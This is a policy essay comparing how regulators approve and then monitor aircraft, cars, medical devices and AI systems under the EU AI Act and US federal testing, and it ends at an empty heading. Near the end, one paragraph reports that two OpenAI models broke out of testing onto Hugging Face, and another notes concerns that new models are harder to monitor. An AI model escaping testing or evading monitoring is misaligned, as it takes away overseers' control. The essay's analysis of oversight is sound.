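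The remaining question was how long the aircraft could keep flying while Boeing worked on the redesign, which the FAA expected by July 2019. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives enough detail for a rough calculation of the risk in those months. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a 30-year life, or 144,000 aircraft-years. At 15.4 crashes, that is about one crash for every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for eight months would add up to 267 aircraft-years, with about a 3% chance of a crash before the redesign. The real figure would be higher, because the fleet would take years to reach 4,800 and the 15.4 crashes would therefore be spread over fewer aircraft-years, but it would still look much less alarming than 15 crashes.

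Even this estimate depended on the FAA's guess that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to MCAS. If 10 in 100 failed, the expected number of crashes before July would rise tenfold, to about 0.3. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose such a figure for a different analysis by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied wildly, and he settled on 1 in 100.

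Boeing had a reason to doubt that figure. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. The result would have given the FAA's analysts grounds to try a higher failure rate, although one simulator session cannot establish how often pilots will fail.

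A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the estimate on 11 December. The committee could not establish who in the agency's senior leadership saw it, because the FAA refused to say. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told investigators that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. In February 2019 Bahrami and other officials described the Lion Air crash to two leaders of the committee as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between October and March, bringing the fleet to 387.

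On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and 157 more people died. Some FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked alike. According to NBC San Diego, the Transportation Department's inspector general later found from emails and interviews that one engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk at more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed. An official said the estimate suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer lacked detailed flight data and did not finish the estimate, so managers never reviewed it. Senior officials chose to wait for the data.

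By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA announced that its review showed "no systemic performance issues". The next day Boeing showed officials that the two flight paths matched, and told them that a part from the wreckage was in a position that allows MCAS to operate. The FAA became the last major regulator to ground the fleet that afternoon.

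The foreign regulators were a little like separate monitors with powers, since they could ban the aircraft from their own airspace. They also had less reputation at stake than the FAA, although many had accepted its certification. They acted a day or two before the FAA did, and on less evidence. But they knew too little to ground the MAX after the first crash, when doing so would have saved 157 lives, and they did not have the FAA's December estimate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, points to part of the reason. Limits on sharing information during an accident investigation leave other countries relying on the regulator in the country of design.

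The FAA may have delayed because it did not want to admit that it had certified an unsafe aircraft. The inspector general's explanation was simpler: the agency habitually waits for detailed data. The FDA's approving office similarly asked for one more comparison on Bextra, and in both cases outsiders cannot easily tell which motive caused the delay. A regulator can prevent some of this waiting by deciding in advance how much evidence it will require. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that, after a fatal crash, the FAA consider cutting the risk it tolerates during repairs to 10–25% of the normal level, because a second crash from the same cause does far more damage than the first.

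### What the FAA had forgotten, and what it never knew

Although the FAA is a single agency, one office in Seattle oversaw Boeing's certification work and a different one oversaw the safety of Boeing aircraft in service. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the safety analyses of MCAS were scattered among several documents, which "could hinder" the transfer of knowledge from the first office to the second. The review did not examine the handover itself, so it did not establish that this problem had caused the delay.

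The inspector general's account suggests a different problem, which is that several FAA certification engineers did not have a full picture of MCAS to pass on to their colleagues in 2017. The FAA began its first detailed analysis of the system in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash, and these engineers said that this was also the first time anyone had fully shown them how it worked.

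Late in certification, Boeing made MCAS more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. FAA test pilots who flew the aircraft knew about the change, according to The Columbian, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not, and neither did the official who agreed to take MCAS out of the manual. The specialists who judged what training pilots would need had also received too little information to understand the system's effect in real operations.

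A combined body is supposed to avoid this kind of loss, but people in the same agency do not automatically learn what their colleagues know. Somebody has to combine what they know, and at the FAA nobody had that job until after an accident. A separate monitor might have exposed the gap in 2017 if it had demanded a complete description of each safety-critical system before accepting responsibility for it. It would have needed enough expertise to recognise an incomplete answer, and Boeing would have had to answer honestly.

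The January review produced a draft report on 8 February. It found that Boeing had complied with the rules and that nothing required corrective action, though it listed some assumptions that could be improved. The draft was still with managers when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, and the FAA never completed it. The reviewers worked in the office that had overseen the certification, which gave them a motive to be lenient, as the reputation argument predicts. But they had also asked whether Boeing had followed the rules, which is a different question from whether the aircraft was safe.

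Later reviews found that the FAA's methods for judging risk after an accident were weak. Congress ordered an assessment by the National Academies of Sciences, whose panel learned that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method behind the December estimate and no formal training in it. The panel recommended independent peer review of such estimates after serious incidents. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian. The inspector general found that the agency had not updated the relevant guidance in over a decade and had no measured data on how pilots react to emergencies, according to HSToday. He recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions.

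Reorganising the FAA to improve oversight has not solved its problem of internal communication. The inspector general's later report, *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024), found that some of the agency's managers still did not know about continuing investigations into allegations that Boeing put undue pressure on the employees who act for the FAA.

### Diesel cars that passed their tests

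Before the EU reformed its car approval system, member states' checks on cars after approval were "virtually non-existent", according to EUbusiness. A manufacturer could have a model approved by the authority of any EU country and then sell it in all of them. The authority relied on laboratory tests, which the manufacturer paid a testing company to carry out.

Volkswagen exploited the predictable tests by fitting its diesel cars with a software defeat device, which recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2011, scientists at the European Commission's own research centre had published road measurements showing that diesel cars far exceeded the limits. The Commission could not withdraw an approval itself. National authorities could, but they did not look for the cause.

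Outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating in the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads. The researchers published their results in 2014. California's air regulator ran its own tests and spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen, which blamed technical faults. The company admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after the Californian and federal regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

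The two American regulators were combined bodies, and both had approved the cars. They had missed the device, but they followed up on the outside evidence. Their power over the next approval finally produced a confession. This supports the argument that a combined body has more leverage over companies. A separate European monitor would have lacked that leverage unless the approver agreed to help.

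The EU responded with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which has applied since September 2020. It requires approval authorities and market surveillance authorities to keep strictly separate roles and work independently. They may belong to one organisation if each has its own structure and management. The law therefore requires the kind of internal separation the FDA has for drugs, but gives the surveillance side its own authority.

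The law also sets a minimum amount of monitoring. EUbusiness' *Dieselgate* (2017) reports that countries must make one check for every 40,000 newly registered vehicles, with emissions tests in at least 20% of the checks. A country that registers 2 million vehicles a year must therefore make at least 50 checks, including 10 with emissions tests. A single well-designed road test can expose a defeat device, because the device is in every car of the affected model. So few tests would be very unlikely to find a fault in one car out of 10,000. They also cannot cover a whole market, so the difficulty is choosing the right models to test.

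The Commission can now check vehicles too, and must do so at its own expense. The Joint Research Centre's *Vehicle Safety Market Surveillance Yearly Report* covers its safety checks from 2019 to 2021. If the Commission's tests cast doubt on an approval, the Regulation's *General Obligations* chapter requires it to immediately inform the approval authority and a forum of national authorities. In 2011 the Commission's scientists had no such procedure for reporting their measurements.

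Separate authorities have not removed the need for outside scrutiny. In 2023, eight years after the ICCT helped to expose Volkswagen, its *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* warned that older diesel models still had high emissions on the road and reminded the authorities of their duty to test for defeat devices.

There is little public evidence about how well the new system works. The Regulation's reporting clause (*Article 90 Reporting*, 2020) required member states to describe their approval and surveillance procedures to the Commission by 1 September 2025, so that it could publish an evaluation a year later. The journalist Teffer (2026) asked the Commission for everything it had received and found that only three of the 27 countries had reported, including Finland and Latvia. An evaluation based on three countries could not show whether independence had improved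 detection across the EU.

Some of the available figures come from approvers checking their own approvals. The Swedish Transport Agency's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* describes emissions checks on cars already in use, of types the agency itself had approved. The agency planned to test 81 vehicles and tested 79, of which 77 passed and 2 failed. It was still investigating one of the failures as an extreme outlier. The rules also allow independent laboratories and other third parties to run such checks, but the agency recorded none. A low failure rate could mean that the cars were clean, or that an approver chose vehicles that were likely to pass.

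The EU has a partial safeguard against the second possibility in another set of checks, which cover carbon dioxide emissions. Approval authorities carry out these checks but must base their choice of vehicles on the Commission's assessment of risk. The Joint Research Centre ranks groups of similar vehicles by how likely they are to deviate from their official values and how much harm a deviation would do. The approver can therefore use its technical knowledge in testing, while another body decides which vehicles it should focus on. This is cheaper than creating a new monitor, though the approver still interprets the results.

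### Self-driving cars in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy self-driving cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers in them. Both agencies also monitor the companies that hold their permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, does not approve car designs before sale, but it has its own monitoring powers. It investigates defects, can order recalls and has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021.

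In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a paid taxi service throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

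Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began briefing officials. What each agency learned depended on what Cruise chose to point out.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 October | Cruise briefs all three agencies without mentioning the dragging |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
| 19 October | The Public Utilities Commission receives the full video |
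| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| November | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars |

The DMV says that the video it saw at the first briefing ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said that it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted some of the showings. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, and the company's first written crash report to NHTSA also left it out.

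The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. Divided oversight therefore helped here. A company that gives several agencies an incomplete account risks that they will compare what they were told, and a single combined body might have had nothing to compare. But the discovery depended on a conversation between officials. The agencies had no shared file of crash evidence, and the Public Utilities Commission received the full video six days after the DMV did.

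The DMV suspended the permits 11 days after it had the video. It did not have to prove a design defect, as NHTSA might have had to in a contested recall. It could suspend the permits on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. An approver with continuing power over a permit can evidently act quickly against its own earlier decision, at least when it can reasonably say that the company misled it. Blaming the company also protects the approver's reputation, so the case is weak evidence of how an approver behaves when the mistake was its own.

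Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month. The penalties came many months after the crash, so they may deter other companies but could not have helped the agencies in October 2023.

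Companies remained the main source of crash information afterwards. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many reports of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems several months late. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault. A monitor without independent access to the data can't easily tell a technical fault from reluctance to report.

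Sometimes the regulator does have a source of information independent of the company. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to record driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a similar incident in Atlanta. Before Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December, the district had recorded further violations after an update that should have prevented them. Officials could use the footage to check whether the update had worked on the street, which they could not do from Waymo's own account. In January 2026 NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that it had contacted the agency the same day.

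### One minister for both roles in Britain

Britain has chosen a more unified system. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport authorises vehicles to drive themselves and also regulates them in use. Each authorised vehicle has a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The minister can demand information from that company, fine it, order it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also requires the minister to monitor how authorised vehicles perform overall and publish a yearly report. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents without assigning blame.

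The Act grew out of a 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The Commissions described an "authorisation authority" and an "in-use regulator" as distinct roles. They thought the in-use regulator was essential because tests before deployment could not show how safe an automated vehicle would be over many millions of miles. They wanted it to compare automated vehicles with human drivers, using evidence from real roads.

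That reasoning supports strong monitoring, but it does not require a second institution. If authorisation is always provisional, the people who granted it need to see what happens next, and they can withdraw it without waiting for another body to persuade them. Britain also has few specialists in automated driving, and two regulators would compete for them. But a minister who has promoted a new industry and authorised its first vehicles would find it awkward to announce that those vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers. The annual report partly addresses this problem, because outsiders can use its figures to press for action even if the minister would prefer to wait.

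The Act allows separation in practice, because the minister can give the work to different agencies. The government planned to start pilot services from 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The people who write the system's procedures can still decide whether the team that assesses performance on the road reports to the team that granted the authorisation or directly to the minister.

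### Medical devices on both sides of the Atlantic

In the EU, a notified body examines the manufacturer of a medical device and, for riskier devices, the design itself. National authorities receive reports of harm and can take a device off the market. The best-known failure of this arrangement involved Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and visited the factory regularly, but it announced its visits, and the company hid the evidence. French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 the French regulator searched the factory, found the silicone and banned the implants. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received them.

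The notified body could inspect the factory but did not collect reports of ruptures, which the surgeons and the regulator had. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Such a duty depends heavily on others sharing their reports with the notified body, because it has no reason to look if it never hears about the ruptures. EU law passed the same year requires unannounced visits at least once every five years. It also makes manufacturers of high-risk devices send regular safety reports to their notified body, which must pass its evaluation to the national authorities.

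The FDA, by contrast, combined pre-market and post-market oversight of medical devices. Until 2019, its device centre had separate offices for reviewing new products, monitoring products in use and enforcing the rules. It then merged them into a single Office of Product Evaluation and Quality, with teams organised by type of device. A team for heart devices, for example, now handles them from the first application to reports of harm and recalls. The centre's leaders argued that staff would make better decisions if they had information from a product's whole life. The Institute of Medicine had made much the same argument about drugs.

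The same agency therefore has merged offices for devices and separate ones for drugs, but a comparison between them would be hard to interpret. Most devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, often without a clinical trial, whereas nearly all new drugs need trials. The pandemic also began within months of the merger and brought the device centre a surge of emergency applications. No published study seems to have tested whether the centre has detected problems faster since 2019.

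*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them, about 6%, to 182 recalls. Some 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. A recall does not always remove a device from use, since the manufacturer may only need to correct its software.

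Early recalls could mean that reviewers let through devices they should have tested further, or that the merged teams were quick to notice faults. The study cannot show which explanation is right. It does suggest that devices should be watched closely in the first year, and that it would help those monitoring them to know what the reviewers left untested. In a merged team, the reviewers may do the monitoring themselves, if deadlines for new applications leave them enough time.

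Reports of harm are a weaker source for these devices than recalls. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging their safety. The FDA designed its report forms for physical products, which break or leak in ways a nurse can see. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may never find out, or may find out a year later and regard it as an ordinary missed diagnosis. An algorithm can also become less accurate as a hospital's patients or scanners change, without any single event that someone would think to report. Merging offices would not solve these problems, because hospitals would still have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses and send those comparisons to the FDA.

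## Who checks AI systems before and after deployment in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends to AI the approach of EU product law, in which a product is assessed before sale and a market surveillance authority monitors it afterwards. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending or policing. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer. For most of the sensitive purposes, the provider makes the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the system before sale, although the authority monitors it afterwards.

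### One hiring system from assessment to withdrawal

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must repeat the check after any substantial modification.

The company enters basic details of the system in a searchable public EU database but keeps the technical documentation to itself until an authority asks for it. According to the Council of the EU's text of the Act, a market surveillance authority can demand full access to that documentation and to the company's training and testing data. It can also see the source code if it gives reasons and other checks have not been enough. An authority can therefore learn a great deal about the system, but it first needs a reason to look, and no independent assessor is there to warn it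 that a test result was borderline.

The documentation must include a plan for monitoring the system in use. Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from deployers, throughout the system's lifetime. It does not require the company to send the results to an authority. Other parts of the Act require the company to report it if it finds that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but nobody outside the company routinely sees the data that might first reveal such a danger.

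An employer that uses the system has its own duties under Article 26. It must monitor the system according to the company's instructions. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the company and then the authority. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell both. It reports ordinary errors only to the company, if at all.

Before first using the system, public employers must also assess how it could affect people's rights. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, as shown in the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most private employers have no such duty, so the authority may not know which of them use the system.

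The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring system would probably count as a breach of fundamental rights.

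The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the report as soon as the provider establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. It also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases, the same as for serious and unexpected drug reactions in the United States
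- 10 days after a death
- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement of EU law

The provider can send an incomplete report first. During its investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This rule matters more for AI than for medicines, because a company can replace the faulty version of an AI system overnight.

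The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. It can restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Because it did not approve the system, it has no earlier decision to defend. However, it starts with little knowledge of the system, and only people who work for the company under investigation can supply more.

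### Where the Act separates the two roles and where it joins them

Other kinds of AI follow different routes. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act at EU level, oversees some of them.

| AI system | Who assesses it before deployment | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|
| Most systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring | The provider | A national authority |
| Biometric systems, unless the provider has fully applied official standards | A notified body | A national authority |
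| The same biometric systems for police, migration or asylum authorities | A national authority | The same authority |
| Medical devices and some other products | Usually a notified body | The authority for that product |
| Systems built on the same company's general-purpose model, with exceptions | The provider, or a notified body acting for the Commission | The AI Office |
| The most capable general-purpose models | Nobody has to approve them | The AI Office |

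Biometric systems identify people from a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. A provider that has fully applied official standards can choose to assess such a system itself. Those standards are late. If they are still not ready when the rules start to apply, every provider of these systems will need an outside assessment.

A notified body that assesses an AI system learns things that would be useful to the market surveillance authority, but the Act gives it little reason to share them. Its staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authority, which appoints and supervises notified bodies, or where a law requires disclosure. The notified body must show its files to the notifying authority on request, but these provisions do not require it to send them to the market surveillance authority when the system goes on sale.

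A member state can narrow this gap by giving both national roles to one authority, which the Act allows as long as the authority stays independent and impartial. The notified body would still make the assessment, so this would not create a fully combined body. But the same officials could obtain both the assessor's files and the incident reports. They might, however, hesitate to expose a failure by a notified body that they had appointed.

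For biometric systems used in policing, migration and asylum, the Act goes further and makes the market surveillance authority act as the notified body, so the same authority checks a system before and after deployment. This will usually be the country's data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions. It will know exactly what it tested, but it will also have a reason to defend its approval. Journalists and researchers can make an approver less reluctant to admit a fault, but they see least in this area and will find it hard to correct the authority's mistakes, because the EU database keeps entries for these systems in a section closed to the public. The provider may not see much either, since its monitoring duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by the police.

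The AI Office also has both roles for some systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives it exclusive authority over the provider when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a system and the general-purpose model it is built on. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body, which it can dismiss immediately for poor work. This will probably affect few systems at first, because biometrics is the only sensitive purpose that can require an outside assessment, and the rule on same-company systems leaves regulated products to national authorities.

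The most capable general-purpose models don't need approval, but the AI Office receives both risk documentation and incident reports from their developers. Developers must report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). EU rules allow these evaluations to involve independent experts and access to a model's source code.

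The AI Office therefore has the main advantage of a combined body, because the people who receive a warning can also read what the developer said earlier about the risk. It has less reason than a drug regulator to defend its past decisions, since it never approved the model. But it lacks the leverage that California's air regulator had over Volkswagen, because a developer does not need the Office's permission to release its next model.

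### A fault that begins in another company's model

Suppose that all the rules for high-risk systems already apply, and that the hiring company builds its product on a general-purpose model from an American developer whose legal representative is in Ireland. When the developer updates the model, the product starts ranking applicants lower if they have taken parental leave. A retailer in Portugal discovers this after several applicants complain.

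| Who | When they hear | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | First, from applicants | Stop using the product |
| The hiring company | Immediately, from the retailer | Correct or withdraw the product |
| The Portuguese authority | From the retailer, or from the hiring company within 15 days | Restrict or withdraw the product in Portugal |
| The Commission | As soon as the Portuguese authority notifies it | Investigate the model and require changes |
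| The model's developer | When the hiring company or the Commission contacts it | Correct the model for every customer |

The Portuguese authority is likely to be the first public body to hear of a problem. It can stop the product but has no power over the model, because Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A national authority may ask the Commission to use that power, but the article sets no deadline for a reply.

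The same update may also have affected a lending product in Poland. The Polish authority would receive the report about that product, and neither national authority would necessarily know about the other's case. The Commission should hear about both, but it could identify their common cause only if the reports named the underlying model and somebody compared them.

The hiring company might not know that the model had changed. The Digital Omnibus requires it to have a written agreement with the developer about the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. A company that breaks this rule now risks a fine. A good agreement would include notice of updates. Without such an agreement, the hiring company could spend much of its 15 days looking for the fault in its own code.

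If the developer sells the hiring product itself, it instead reports to the AI Office, which can act on both the product and the model. The Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in Ireland, where the developer has its representative. Although the people harmed are in Portugal, the Digital Omnibus requires the Office to notify Portugal only before it restricts or withdraws the product there.

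The Portuguese authority still supervises the retailer, so it may learn of the problem that way. It can then send the AI Office a reasoned request to act against the developer. The Act gives the Office up to four months to say whether it will open a case, though it may be much quicker. The EU took less than four months to turn its safety committee's advice on strontium ranelate into a binding decision.

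When the AI Office handles the whole case, it learns of the incident directly from the developer instead of through a national authority, but the authority closest to the victims depends on the Office to deal with the provider. Most companies that build products on somebody else's model will be in the first version of the example, where the Omnibus leaves responsibility divided between national authorities and the Commission.

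### What was in place by December 2026

Most of these checks have yet to begin, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. One official reason for the delay was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

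The postponement delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of deployers, but not Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reports. Providers of high-risk systems have therefore formally had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, though in practice the duty seems to apply to few systems until the classification rules take effect.

Even after that, the high-risk rules will not cover a system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, further units of the same type and model share this exemption, so the hiring company could launch its product in November 2027 and keep selling it outside the high-risk rules for years. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but companies that want to keep it have a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities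 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The guidance on incident rules is also late. The law required it by August 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft, with a reporting form, that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it. The Commission has a separate form for the most capable models and has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may encourage reports from companies that would otherwise stay silent for fear of legal consequences.

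The Omnibus also dropped a proposed compulsory template for companies' monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Companies can then fit monitoring to their products, but an authority may find it harder to compare, for example, two hiring systems whose makers measure different things.

Few national authorities were ready on time. Every member state had to name a single point of contact for the Act by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* by the journalist 高 (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor. No public source seems to count the countries that have combined the notifying and market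 surveillance roles.

The missing contacts could also delay action by the AI Office. National authorities must send their requests to the Office through the single point of contact, and the Office replies the same way. A country without a single point of contact has no official way to warn the Office about a system that only the Office can stop.

The AI Office has started work, but with few people. Days before its new powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Office accepts complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models, and it has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These channels give it some information sources that developers do not control.

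OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models broke out of testing and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Developers had been required to report serious incidents since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to. If Benifei was right, the problem was that the responsible office depended on the company to report the incident. Separating pre-deployment from post-deployment oversight was not to blame, because under the law risk documentation and incident reports already went to that same office.

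By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The request for the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not have complete incident reports, though some of the incidents may not have met the legal definition. Neither the Commission nor the national authorities seems to have published a count of the reports received, so outsiders cannot check whether companies are meeting the deadlines.

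### The dispute over fragmentation

The Act divides monitoring by sector as well as by country. Generally, the financial supervisor monitors a bank's AI system, the device authority monitors a medical device, and the data protection authority monitors a police system. If all three run on the same model, three authorities in each country may each see part of the same fault, while only the Commission can deal with the model. The Digital Omnibus warns against overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and uneven enforcement.

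Some of this division makes sense, because a financial supervisor is better placed than an AI specialist to recognise an unsound lending decision. Dividing the work by country is harder to justify when the same system runs unchanged in all 27 member states.

The Commission's answer, as far as it has given one, is the larger role that the Omnibus gave the AI Office. The law's preamble says that giving the Office exclusive authority over systems that a company builds on its own model will bring "coherence, clarity and effectiveness", and that national authorities should keep the sectors with specialised supervision. This answer is convincing for a large developer that sells its own products, but it does not help the hiring company in the first version of the example.

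Other critics doubt that the AI Office can do the job it already has. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement. In Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify these, for example by checking safety test results. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

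Moving work to Brussels also does not guarantee that supervisors there can share warnings freely. The AI Office is now responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The preamble to the Omnibus says that the two sets of supervisors should exchange views regularly, but that they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A company that expects an investigation has a strong reason to refuse.

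## Who checks AI systems before and after deployment in the United States and elsewhere?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Federal agencies test the most capable AI models before release, mainly for national security risks, and state laws require developers to report some serious incidents after release. The federal tests began under voluntary agreements with a few companies, and state legislators passed their laws because they did not want to wait for Congress, so nobody planned this division of oversight. Regulators such as the FDA oversee AI in the products they regulate, but no agency regulates general-purpose models in the same way.

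### Federal testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, tests models for the federal government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for such tests since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

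The agreements also cover assessment after deployment, so CAISI is formally a combined pre- and post-deployment body. But it cannot approve or forbid anything. If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides whether to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

President Trump added a second layer of oversight on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which may happen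 before the public release. Developers can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The order moved influence away from CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that the order shared responsibility for testing among several security bodies, including the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, rather than giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

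The order does not set out what the government may do with a bad result. It expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, and it does not arrange for anyone to monitor a model after release. The order does create a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies look for software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, but the clearinghouse is not designed to collect reports of models misbehaving. Because the classified test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that is dangerous in some other way could fall outside the framework.

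### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

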